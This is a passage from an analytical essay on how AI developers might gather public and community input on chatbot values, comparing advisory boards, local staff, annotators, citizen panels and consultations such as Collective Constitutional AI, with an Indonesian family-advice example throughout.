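Members can lose touch with the people they represent even when nobody threatens them. After two years of meetings, a member may know the developer's product manager better than any family in Surabaya. She may also value the fee, hope for a job, or learn to request only what engineers describe as feasible, and any of this can affect her advice even if she isn't corrupt.

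Participants at the 2023 workshop wanted researchers to pay community members properly, because otherwise only people with time and money can take part. But Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recognise that people who need the money may not feel free to refuse or criticise a project. They recommend that funders give money directly to community partners rather than through the researchers.

The equivalent for the Jakarta board would be an independent trust, like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board, and fixed terms that the developer could not end early. Members could then criticise the chatbot without risking their income.

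But freeing a member from dependence on the developer doesn't automatically make her accountable to Indonesians. With a guaranteed salary and a term that nobody can end, she may answer to no one. Letting the groups that nominated her recall her would provide some accountability, but a religious organisation could use that power to remove a member who had defended women's right to live alone. Secure terms protect her from her own community as well as from the company, so making her more accountable to that community also makes her less independent. Allowing recall only for misconduct or persistent absence would be a reasonable compromise, though a group would then have to keep a member who had changed her mind.

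### Knowledge and a mandate

Townsend and Lupin distinguish speaking *as* a member of a group from speaking *for* it. A woman who describes how her aunt settled a quarrel is speaking as an Indonesian, and what she says binds nobody else. To speak for a group, in their view, she must have its authorisation and intend to speak on its behalf, and her listeners must recognise that she is doing so. Members of the Jakarta board could easily meet the last two conditions, but authorisation is harder to get, and most of the proposed remedies don't help with it. Reserved seats make a board more varied and independent funding makes it freer, but neither means that Indonesians have authorised it to speak for them.

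Nomination by outside groups comes closest to making a board representative. A delegate elected by a migrant workers' union may speak for its members on the subjects they gave her. A board of 12 such delegates could truthfully report what 12 organisations thought, but it could not claim to speak for the many Indonesians who belong to none of them.

Salkin, by contrast, thinks an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating them as one, as when people act as if "a sole Black person in a room" speaks for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin object that this gives the audience too much power. A developer could get approval for its chatbot by listening only to Indonesians who were ready to give it. But Salkin is describing how people acquire influence, and she doesn't think an audience can authorise anyone this way. She wants listeners to consider whether the group has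 authorised a speaker, or would, before they treat her as its voice. So on both views, a developer can make a board influential by listening to it but can't give it a mandate.

A board has a much better claim to supply knowledge about a diverse population than to represent it. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* finds that models and tests tend to improve when native speakers and culturally diverse raters help make them. In one project on Danish culture, questions from native speakers worked much better than automatically translated ones. In other projects, communities that helped design tests of bias changed which stereotypes and everyday situations the tests covered.

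People can check such contributions without knowing who authorised them. If the board predicts that a certain answer will offend older relatives, the developer can test this by showing the answer to 500 older Indonesians. Selection bias still matters, because a board of professors may never think to raise a problem that factory workers have. But for this purpose, the developer can address it fairly simply by choosing members with a wide range of experience, and the seats don't have to match the population.

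Many recommendations combine a prediction with a value judgement. The board may well be right that an answer would humiliate a woman's father, but advising the chatbot not to give it also requires a judgement about how much his humiliation matters compared with her freedom. Knowing a great deal about Indonesian families doesn't entitle anyone to make that judgement for them. The developer should therefore ask the board to state its predictions and value judgements separately, and should not advertise the result as what Indonesians want.

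This distinction also affects which powers a board should have. A board needs only knowledge to justify a short delay to investigate bad answers to women in danger. Letting its family rule take effect unless the developer rejects it is harder to justify, because the board would be setting a default for people who never chose its members. The best defence of that arrangement is that the developer has no mandate from Indonesians either, and usually knows less about them.

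## Local hiring and local annotators

A developer that knows less about Indonesian families than its advisory board does could narrow the gap by hiring Indonesians. Unlike most board members, an employee can see unreleased models and attend the meetings where colleagues make decisions, though how much she can change depends on her job.

### What each job can change

| Job | What the person can change | Who can overrule them |
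|---|---|---|
| Policy staff | Proposed wording for the model constitution, and the company's reading of local law | Whoever approves the final text |
| Engineers | Training data, the reward model, filters and run-time instructions | Managers who decide what to release |
| Evaluators | Test questions and scoring guides, and so which failures colleagues hear about | Managers who release the model anyway |
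| Contracted annotators | Their own choices between answers | Staff who write the instructions and discard work they consider poor |

The gap in influence between engineers and annotators is especially large. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a Meta dataset in which 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons between chatbot answers. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, or about 0.03 per cent of the total. The researchers had a model write 1,146 questions for annotators to use, and told it to avoid politics, human rights and emotional health. That instruction influenced the dataset's subjects more than any single annotator could, although annotators could ask their own questions about other subjects.

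Local offices also employ sales and support staff, who can't change the model. They can pass on complaints, but mostly from customers who pay enough to have a contact at the company.

### New offices in India

When Anthropic (2026) opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, it said that its India team would help businesses design and build products with Claude. The company plans to hire for a wide range of jobs there, so some of the staff may work on the model itself. But the announcement gives the office no role in choosing Claude's values. Nearly half of Claude's use in India is for computing and mathematics, so the team will probably hear more customer complaints about code than about the advice Claude gives on family matters.

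Anthropic began a company-wide effort to collect better training data in ten Indian languages six months before the office opened, and it reports that this improved its models. The company is also building tests on subjects such as farming and law with Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project, and experts from Indian non-profits.

OpenAI has announced plans for offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru to "better serve users and partners in India". India is the second-largest market for both companies' chatbots, which is reason enough for a company to open an office there, even if its staff there have no say over the model. A company can also get local help without hiring anyone locally. OpenAI found the experts who wrote its IndQA test, including a chess grandmaster and a Telugu screenwriter, through partner organisations.

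### Whom an employee answers to

Suppose a developer hires a woman from Surabaya to evaluate its chatbot's Indonesian answers. She notices that the chatbot treats *malu* as private embarrassment, and persuades an engineer to fix it within a fortnight. She may have done more for Indonesian users than a board that meets twice a year. But her contract requires her to follow her manager's instructions and keep the company's secrets. If the company prefers a default that keeps people chatting longer, she can object, but she must still help build it or risk her job.

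Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 people in the United States who worked on language data, and held a focus group with five practitioners, for *Advancing Data Equity*. They found persistent tension between commercial aims and commitments to fairness. The sample is small, and they recruited some people through their own professional networks, so the findings may not apply to staff elsewhere. Still, an employee in Jakarta whose job depends on a distant head office would probably feel at least as much pressure.

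Employees can sometimes get a company to reverse a decision, as Google's did when they petitioned against its ethics council. But a dozen employees in Jakarta would have much less influence, and they might disagree with one another about relations between fathers and daughters.

Hiring also favours people who have a degree, speak good English and live near a large city, since jobs at technology companies usually require all three. The woman from Surabaya can still supply useful knowledge, but no Indonesian voter or organisation has authorised her to speak for them, and her upbringing may be a poor guide to life in a fishing village in Maluku.

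### Who becomes an annotator

Developers need far more annotators than employees, so annotators could be a more varied group, but the same kinds of people tend to dominate. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, was an early attempt to collect preferences from many countries, with 1,500 annotators from 75 countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65 per cent of these annotators were white and over 40 per cent came from the United States or Britain. Only 1 per cent of PRISM's comparisons were in a language other than English.

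Community Alignment raised that figure to 66 per cent. However, about 82 per cent of its Indian annotators had completed a post-secondary course or done some graduate study, 69 per cent were men, and 74 per cent were under 35. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match the people who use generative AI in each country, not the whole population, but their sample didn't match that group either. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

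The researchers then selected subsets of annotators that roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't do the same for education, and about 74 per cent of the Indians in the balanced subset still had a post-secondary qualification or some graduate study. They classified Indians' ethnicity as Indo-Aryan, Dravidian or other. The Tamil writer who campaigns against caste and the Tamil parents who disagree would both count as Dravidian, so a sample could match the target but include only one side of their argument.

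Every annotator also needed some English, even those who compared answers in Hindi. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that managers could check their work. IndQA's experts had to know English too, and they supplied English translations of their questions so that others could check them. The developer seems to require English mainly because it has too few people who can read the other languages. Hiring local staff could help a great deal, because an auditor who reads Hindi can check the work of an annotator who knows no English.

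A developer who tried to correct the imbalance by, say, counting answers from annotators with less schooling five times would still learn little about people who know no English and can't use the software. About 178 of Community Alignment's 1,192 Indian annotators had no more than secondary education, but all of them knew some English and could use the software.

Smaller projects often depend on students. Muthugala and colleagues had Sri Lankan undergraduates and graduate students from several ethnic backgrounds check the questions in their test of Sri Lankan values. They also asked five Sri Lankans whether the material was representative, and all five said it was. Students are well placed to notice a bad translation, but their agreement is weak evidence of what older people think.

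### Using surveys instead of annotators

Agarwal and colleagues tried to reach a wider range of people by using an existing survey that had interviewed nationally representative samples in person in 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday questions with a preferred and a rejected reply. This produced about 500,000 examples. A farmer in Zimbabwe could therefore influence the training data without owning a computer or speaking English.

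The researchers trained separate versions of a small Llama model for five countries. On a different measure of culture, the new models' scores were up to 27.7 per cent closer to the target country's than those of models adapted by other methods. But the countries' scores came from surveys of middle managers. The researchers also paid people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge which answers were more typical of their country, and they tended to choose the new models' answers. The recruitment website had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to repeat the test there.

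The method avoids some of the bias in hiring, but it gives the farmer less control over what the model learns from her. She told an interviewer how important she thinks obedience is in a child. A language model then generated a fictional family dispute and the advice she would supposedly prefer, and nobody asked her whether she did.

### Annotators can choose only from the answers they see

Even a perfectly representative group of annotators can't train a model to give advice that never appears among the answers they choose from. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using samples that matched each population on age, gender, education and region. For a set of everyday questions, people chose between answers that expressed different values. Their preferences varied widely within every country, but varied little between countries on the values studied. The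 English answers of 21 language models matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people.

Developers usually ask a model the same question several times and have annotators compare the answers. When the researchers generated answers this way, only about 15 per cent of the sets of four included one that favoured traditional values. When they instead asked each model to write four answers together that represented "diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent. Answers that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression also became more common, rising from 30 to 53 per cent.

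Suppose Indonesian annotators who want traditional advice see 1,000 sets of answers in total. At these rates, they could choose a traditional answer about 150 times under the usual method and 600 times under the new one. The developer would get four times as many chances to learn their preference without hiring more annotators. If all four answers in a set told the daughter to announce her decision at dinner, an annotator who favoured patience could only pick the most politely worded one.

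Training a model to favour a particular kind of value worked much better with the more varied answers. The trained model beat the original in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons, whereas training on the usual sets of answers did little better than chance. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so these experiments show that a model can learn such preferences but not that people liked its new answers.

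### How much annotators' backgrounds explain

Companies often try to diversify their annotators by recruiting set numbers of women, older people or members of ethnic groups. This is more useful if these traits explain why annotators disagree. Most of the evidence on this comes from people who labelled offensive English text, which is rather different from judging family advice.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed whether annotators labelled tweets as sexist. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the labels, while annotators' demographic traits and unexplained variation shared the remaining 8 per cent. The 8 per cent doesn't measure how much of the disagreement between annotators their traits explain, because much of the 92 per cent presumably comes from some tweets being plainly sexist and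 others plainly not. If traits accounted for 2 of the remaining 8 percentage points, they would explain a quarter of the variance that the tweets didn't.

A small share of the total can also hide a large difference between groups. In the same analysis, the odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If the comparison group called a tweet sexist half the time, annotators from Africa would do so about 6 per cent of the time. A few unusual annotators could produce that result if the African group was small.

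*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reported effects of race and age among 262 annotators who rated how offensive online comments were. On a five-point scale, Black annotators' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than White annotators', while women's and men's ratings hardly differed. But Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the ratings and found no trait that had a reliable effect by itself. The findings probably differ because each person rated about 50 comments, and an analysis that doesn't account for individual rating habits can attribute one harsh annotator's 50 ratings to her ethnic group.

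Maurer and colleagues examined four datasets with more than 8,000 annotators in total. Annotators' traits mattered more in combination with each other or with the wording of a comment than on their own. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and women seemed to object more strongly to slurs about prostitution. The method is designed to discount small or uncertain effects, so it may have missed some real ones.

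This may explain a preliminary result described in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022). Annotators of one dataset agreed little overall (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but members of many demographic groups agreed closely with each other and differed from the majority. Two groups can give the same average rating and still disagree sharply about particular comments.

Quotas also don't guarantee a stable result. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split one dataset's annotators into two halves with similar traits, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. A developer that hired a second group of Indonesians with the same mix of ages and religions might therefore get different results. The developer would do better to put particular questions to the people affected by them. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women of different backgrounds label slurs aimed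 at women, and a developer could ask people from several castes to judge advice about marriage between castes.

### Pay and control

In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) question who benefits from this work. They imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of cultural objects to improve a company's image generator. The company pays her once and keeps the data and the model. It then charges for the improved generator, so her neighbours have to buy a product that their community helped to make. A textbook publisher may decide it no longer needs the Vietnamese experts it used to pay. More accurate images of Vietnamese people can also help someone impersonate them.

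The three researchers invented the case but based it on their experience of similar projects. The argument applies at least as well to chatbots. An Indonesian who corrects a chatbot's treatment of *malu* helps the company sell to other Indonesians, but has no power to stop the company from using the same knowledge to write more persuasive advertisements.

Annotators' pay varies widely. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, while Agarwal and colleagues paid their evaluators $8. A degree may help someone explain a choice in English, but it doesn't make their preference about family advice worth more. Conditions can be much worse in commercial work. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.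 All four of the workers it interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

The best reply to Dalal and colleagues is that such work corrects errors that nobody else would notice. Without a native-speaking linguist, the researchers who tested models on Igbo culture might have accepted the generous marks Gemini gave to wrong explanations. If Igbo speakers refused to help until they owned the model, their families would probably keep getting wrong answers, and the company would lose very little.

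This is a good reason to take part, but it does little to justify the terms. Dalal and colleagues don't want communities to stay away either, but want them to have more ownership and power. A developer could offer continuing payments, free access for the community and a licence that limits harmful uses. Te Hiku Media attached similar conditions to its Māori recordings, which it could do because it held the data. An individual annotator who asked for the same terms would probably lose the job to someone who didn't.

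### What hiring can and cannot supply

A developer could benefit greatly from local workers if it spent its money well. It could employ auditors who read Javanese and Sundanese, help older annotators in person, offer everyone a real choice of answers, and pay evaluators to look for failures before a release. Users would then get fewer answers based on a misunderstanding of their customs, and the developer would understand more accurately how Indonesians disagree.

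Suppose 1,000 carefully chosen annotators split 60 to 40 over whether the chatbot should encourage the daughter to wait. The developer still has to decide whether to make the majority's preference the default for everyone. The annotators were paid to compare answers on their own and may never have heard why others chose differently. An Indonesian manager could understand the decision better than someone in San Francisco, but she would be making it for the company.

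## Public panels and random selection as an alternative

The 1,000 annotators who split 60 to 40 over the daughter's job offer each compared answers alone, and a company manager had to choose the default. A public panel would change both. An organiser usually chooses ordinary people by lot, pays them to hear evidence and debate it for several days, and asks them for a recommendation. The 99 members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and recommended that the country replace its constitutional ban. They had no power to change the constitution themselves, but Irish voters did so in a 2018 referendum.

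AI companies have borrowed the idea of asking the public, but they usually leave out the days of debate and make the final decision themselves.

### Choosing members by lot

A randomly selected panel of 100 has a more than 99 per cent chance of including someone from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, while a board of 12 chosen the same way has less than an even chance. Random selection also stops a developer from filling the seats with its staff's acquaintances. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends it in *Open Democracy* (2020) as a form of equality, because everyone has the same chance of a seat.

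Random selection gives everyone an equal chance of being invited, but most people decline, and those who accept may hold different views from those who don't. Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 Indonesians, of whom 6,000 want the chatbot to present both views of a family dispute and 4,000 want it to defer to elders. If 6 per cent of the first group accept but only 3 per cent of the second do, there will be 360 volunteers who want both views and 120 who favour deference. A panel of 100 drawn at random from these volunteers would have about 25 members who favour deference, instead of 40.

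Organisers usually balance a panel by age, sex, region and education, but this helps only as far as those traits predict people's opinions. They can also balance it by people's views on the subject itself. Climate Assembly UK balanced its members in 2020 partly by how worried they were about climate change. An organiser in Jakarta could ask candidates about obeying parents before drawing names.

Members may also change their minds during the discussion, which is partly its purpose but makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the panel starts at 60 to 40 in favour of presenting both views and ends at 80 to 20. Other Indonesians might move the same way if they had four days to think, or the organiser might have invited better speakers for one side. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens shouldn't have to defer blindly to a small group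 whose discussion they took no part in. Her objection is strong against a panel that makes rules by itself, but weaker against one that publishes its reasons and gives the wider public some way to reject its rules.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's 2023 consultation was an early attempt to get the public's principles into a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the company and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match by race because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably removed many of the people who already had the least say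 over AI.

Participants used a version of the website Polis to vote on short statements and add their own, without discussing them. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, hateful remarks and requests that training could not satisfy, such as reporting crimes to the police, which left 275 statements.

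Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers ranked each statement, s, by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2)

They kept the statements that scored at least about 0.72, a threshold that gave the public's constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. If 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.57 and fail, even if the first group was twice as large, so that 83 per cent of all participants agreed.

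*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, since a statement needed the agreement of about 72 per cent of *each* group to pass. But the rule protects only the groups that the software finds. If a religious minority made up 5 per cent of one group and all its members rejected a statement, the statement could still score 0.95.

The rule also leaves the most disputed questions out of the constitution. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other want a chatbot to put the individual first in family disputes. That statement scores 0.18. If everyone else wants it to defer to elders, the opposite statement scores 0.08. Neither is included, so the daughter receives whatever advice the model had already learned to give. Requiring consensus stops a majority from writing its view into the rules but doesn't remove a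 majority view that is already the model's default.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. It tended to recast contentious subjects in positive terms instead of refusing. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The lower bias therefore isn't evidence that participants got the behaviour they voted for.

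### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, but it admitted that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a more international exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, Kenya, India and Japan. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of 37 people for each of the other 18 countries, which is too few to show how people within most of those countries disagree.

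Each participant considered 5 to 20 questions on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining the ranking, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, which could make the public's views look closer to the Model Spec than they are.

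The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To find possible rule changes, OpenAI had a reasoning model search for patterns in the disagreements and test new wording, while a researcher read people's preferences and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt.

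According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, these were the main results.

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted, as a clarification that the model may write it |
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
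| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until further research and product work |

The refusal is easy to defend. Participants compared answers to individual requests and may not have considered the wider social effects. A letter that looks harmless when sent to one voter can do harm when similar letters go to a million. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still forbid individualised campaign messages, even when a person checks each one. But the company could have explained this argument to the participants and asked them again. It also adopted its changes without asking them whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

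This leaves the public in much the same position as the board whose advice a developer may ignore. Participants could point out where the rules differed from their own preferences, but OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the replies and made the decision.

### Later exercises, and one in Taiwan

OpenAI's next publication, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), kept more of the disagreement. It contains about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 questions, and participants in the study wrote many of the criteria themselves. One question concerns the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full collection includes criteria for avoiding moral or religious commentary, for explaining the Islamic context, and for pointing out the power that men hold.

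A shorter version keeps up to four criteria for each question, chosen because people rated them highly and they don't conflict. For the Senegal question, the criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and some mention of gender equality. They no longer include the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. OpenAI doesn't list Senegal among those participants' countries, so the dominant views on rural Senegal probably came from elsewhere.

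They also tested whether the criteria predicted other people's preferences, recruiting 297 newcomers from 31 countries and bringing back 685 of the original participants. When two new answers differed in score, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newcomers made this one of the most geographically varied exercises published in 2026, but they averaged fewer than ten per country, too few to stand in for a national panel.

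Taiwan has held something closer to a randomly selected public panel. In 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and picked about 450 volunteers to reflect the population. They met online in small groups to discuss scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. Within months, Taiwan's parliament passed a law that made large platforms verify who was paying for advertisements. Audrey Tang and Green present the assembly in *6-Pack of Care* as proof that the public can steer technology from below. Tang was the minister in charge, so this is not a neutral assessment.

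The Taiwanese panel differed from OpenAI's in that its members talked to each other and a legislature could force companies to act on what they said. But it had an easier subject, since hardly anyone wants to see more scams, while many fathers want chatbots to tell daughters to stay at home.

### A constitution that records disagreement

A panel that can't agree about the daughter could write the disagreement down. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for sovereign models, with Denmark as its example. Citizens would continually suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide what went into the model constitution. The document would have separate sections, so that people could revise one without reopening the rest, and every provision would have a recorded source.

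The first draft would use material that already has some public standing. The researchers suggest using a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, who ranked the welfare society, freedom, trust, equality before the law and gender equality highest. They would add Danish and European law as a minimum standard, along with the ethical codes of doctors, journalists and social workers, who have dealt with many of the same situations for decades.

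The committee would mark each provision in one of three ways. A provision is *settled* if discussion produces wording that no one seriously objects to. It is *contested* if people still disagree after an informed discussion, in which case the constitution gives a main version and one or more minority versions. It is *underdetermined* if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the model will operate under several countries' laws.

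Suppose Danes disagreed about whether a chatbot should encourage an 18-year-old to move out against her parents' wishes. The main version might support her choice, while a minority version might tell the model to suggest talking to a relative first. Both would have equal standing in the text, with a note of who proposed each and why. The same committee would write both, because a separate body might draft the minority's version badly. A model could then present both positions, use the main one unless a service had adopted the other, or pass the question to a person.

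If the constitution records the losing side's wording as well as the winning side's, a later committee can adopt the losing wording, as judges sometimes adopt an earlier dissent. An auditor can also use the record to check whether the same community loses every time.

However, a disagreement counts as contested only if it belongs to a constituency rather than to individuals. The rule is meant to stop anyone with an unusual opinion from demanding a paragraph. But surveys find that most disagreement about values lies within countries and cuts across the usual groups. If every religion and region in Denmark split evenly over the 18-year-old, the committee might find no constituency behind the dispute, even though it divided half the country's families. The committee would do better to accept any view that a substantial share of a random panel still held after discussion.

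### Testing the process with simulated citizens

Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process, mainly to see whether bad-faith citizens could take it over, but have not yet tried it with real people. Each run had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half randomly chosen citizens. Citizens made 20 proposals in each of 100 rounds, and every proposal had a hidden label, harmful or harmless. Good-faith committee members judged proposals correctly 85 per cent of the time, while bad-faith members voted for the wrong result 95 per cent of the time. A proposal needed half the votes to pass.

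A run counted as a success if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless. The researchers looked for the largest share of bad-faith citizens at which at least 95 per cent of runs still succeeded. This share was 55 per cent when these citizens proposed harmful rules, 80 per cent when they only flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and 65 per cent when half used each strategy. The researchers then varied the number of developers on the committee. The table shows the results for the mixed strategy when at least 75 per cent of citizens acted in bad faith.

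| Seats held by developers | Median share of adopted provisions that were harmless |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

These figures look like strong evidence for putting developers in charge, but they follow almost entirely from the assumptions. If b of the 50 members act in bad faith, the expected number of votes for a harmful proposal is:

0.95b + 0.15(50 − b)

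This reaches the 25 votes needed when b is about 22. In the simulation, every developer acts in good faith, so all the bad-faith members are citizens. When developers hold 75 per cent of the seats, there are only 12 or 13 citizens, and harmful rules almost never pass, however many citizens are malicious. When developers hold 25 per cent, there are 37 or 38 citizens, and if three-quarters of the population acts in bad faith, about 28 of those citizens will too.

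By the same formula, giving developers more seats makes harmful proposals more likely to pass if the developers are the bad actors. Suppose all the citizens are honest and the developers, with half the seats, vote as the simulated bad actors did. A harmful proposal would then get 27 or 28 votes on average and would usually pass. With 75 per cent of the seats, developers could pass anything they liked. Beltoft and colleagues recognise that giving developers so many seats reduces citizens' power, but a company with a financial interest in pleasing a government, or in keeping people chatting, cannot safely be treated as the incorruptible half of a committee.

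The hidden labels are an even bigger difficulty. Suppose most citizens on the committee favour a rule that the chatbot should encourage a daughter to wait before accepting a job in another city, and the developers oppose it. If the programmer labels the rule harmful, the simulation counts the citizens as attacking the constitution and the developers as protecting it. If the programmer labels it harmless, the developers are blocking a good rule, even though the members and their votes are the same. Most people would accept the label for a rule against helping people build bombs, so the simulation is informative about attacks of that kind. For a dispute about values, it assumes an answer to the question the committee was set up to discuss.

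Even with no bad-faith citizens, the queue held an average of 465 items at the end of a run, and 23 per cent of the harmless proposals never got into the document. This happened because the committee could handle only 20 items a round, while the citizens produced 20 new proposals as well as challenges to old ones. A consultation that invited a whole country to comment on a chatbot would probably face this problem long before an organised attack.

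### How panels compare with boards

A panel and a board have different weaknesses, and neither has much power over a developer by itself.

| | Public panel chosen by lot | Standing advisory board |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Better, though people who decline invitations are missing | Poor if the developer chooses the members |
| Expertise | Members depend on the experts they hear | Members can learn how training and testing work |
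| Continuity | The panel usually breaks up after reporting | Members can check what the developer did |
| Cost | High for each question | Lower, and spread over the year |
| Safety of members | They can remain anonymous and serve once | Their names and opinions become known |
| Power over the developer | Only what a contract or law provides | The same, plus the ability to keep complaining |

A panel of 100 that meets for four days takes 400 days of people's time, compared with 144 days a year for a board of 12 that meets for one day a month. In Indonesia the organiser would also have to pay for interpreters and travel between islands. The time and expense are reasonable for a question such as how a chatbot should treat family disputes, but not for correcting each badly worded greeting.

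Software might make it cheaper to keep a panel's views up to date. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes building a small reward model of each participant's preferences and letting a "jury" of these models vote on the chatbot's possible answers. As opinions changed, the developer could add new jurors by asking new people a few questions, without retraining the chatbot. So far Freedman has tested this only on simulated people, including a group with invented 16th-century morals. A model of a juror also can't listen to the daughter and reconsider, so the jury would work like a cheaper opinion poll, without a panel's deliberation.

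Anonymity protects panel members from the press and the government better than it protects them from each other. A gay man who speaks in a group of ten strangers can't know whether one of them lives near his parents. Organisers could collect unsigned accounts in advance, through groups that people like him already trust, and read them to the whole panel. The panel would then hear about such experiences without any member having to reveal their own.

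An outside institution's most useful source of power is an alternative supplier. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen, a Chinese model with public weights, partly to follow the company's own constitution. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million. An Indonesian ministry could afford a $40 million project more easily than a charity could, and a developer would have more reason to take a panel seriously if the ministry might train a rival model on the panel's rules.

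### A design that uses both

Eastern Belgium's German-speaking community already combines the two. Since 2019 it has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, all of whom have served on earlier panels. The council chooses subjects for larger panels, whose broad membership is drawn by lot, and later checks what the regional parliament did with their recommendations.

A similar arrangement in Indonesia could give value judgements to a panel and technical work to a board. Every two years, a panel of 100 people chosen by lottery would decide how the chatbot should handle a few contested subjects. An independent trust, paid in advance by the developer, would run the lottery and choose the speakers. The board would have 12 members, half of them former panel members chosen by lot and half nominated by outside groups for their expertise.

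Before the panel met, the board would collect examples of the chatbot's real answers and predict how different families would react to them. Suppose that, after four days, 63 members wanted the chatbot to describe both talking to the parents directly and going through a relative, while 37 wanted it to start with the relative. The constitution would contain both versions, marked as contested. The chatbot would use the majority's version by default and the minority's when a user asked for it. Neither version would apply to a daughter who described threats or violence, because the panel would have no authority to weaken the minimum protections.

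The trust would then show both versions, with the panel's reasons, to a separate random sample of 1,000 Indonesians. This partly answers Lafont, because people who hadn't attended could object. If 70 per cent of the sample preferred the minority's version, the next panel would have to reconsider the question, and the developer should not claim in the meantime that Indonesians had approved its default.

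The work would then return to the board, whose members would turn the two versions into test questions, run them on each new model and publish the results. They could briefly delay a release that gave worse answers to women in danger, but they could not rewrite the panel's decision just because they disliked it. The developer could reject the panel's rule only within a fixed period, and it would have to publish its reasons.

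Under this design, the panel's members would still have no mandate from Indonesian voters, since a lottery picks people without asking the rest of the country to authorise them. Indonesia's parliament could give the panel some of that authority by establishing it in law, which would also bind developers that had never agreed to take part. But a government that wanted flattering answers about itself would then have a reason to interfere with the lottery or the choice of speakers. The law would have to leave both to a body that ministers could not dismiss, and let outsiders watch the draw.
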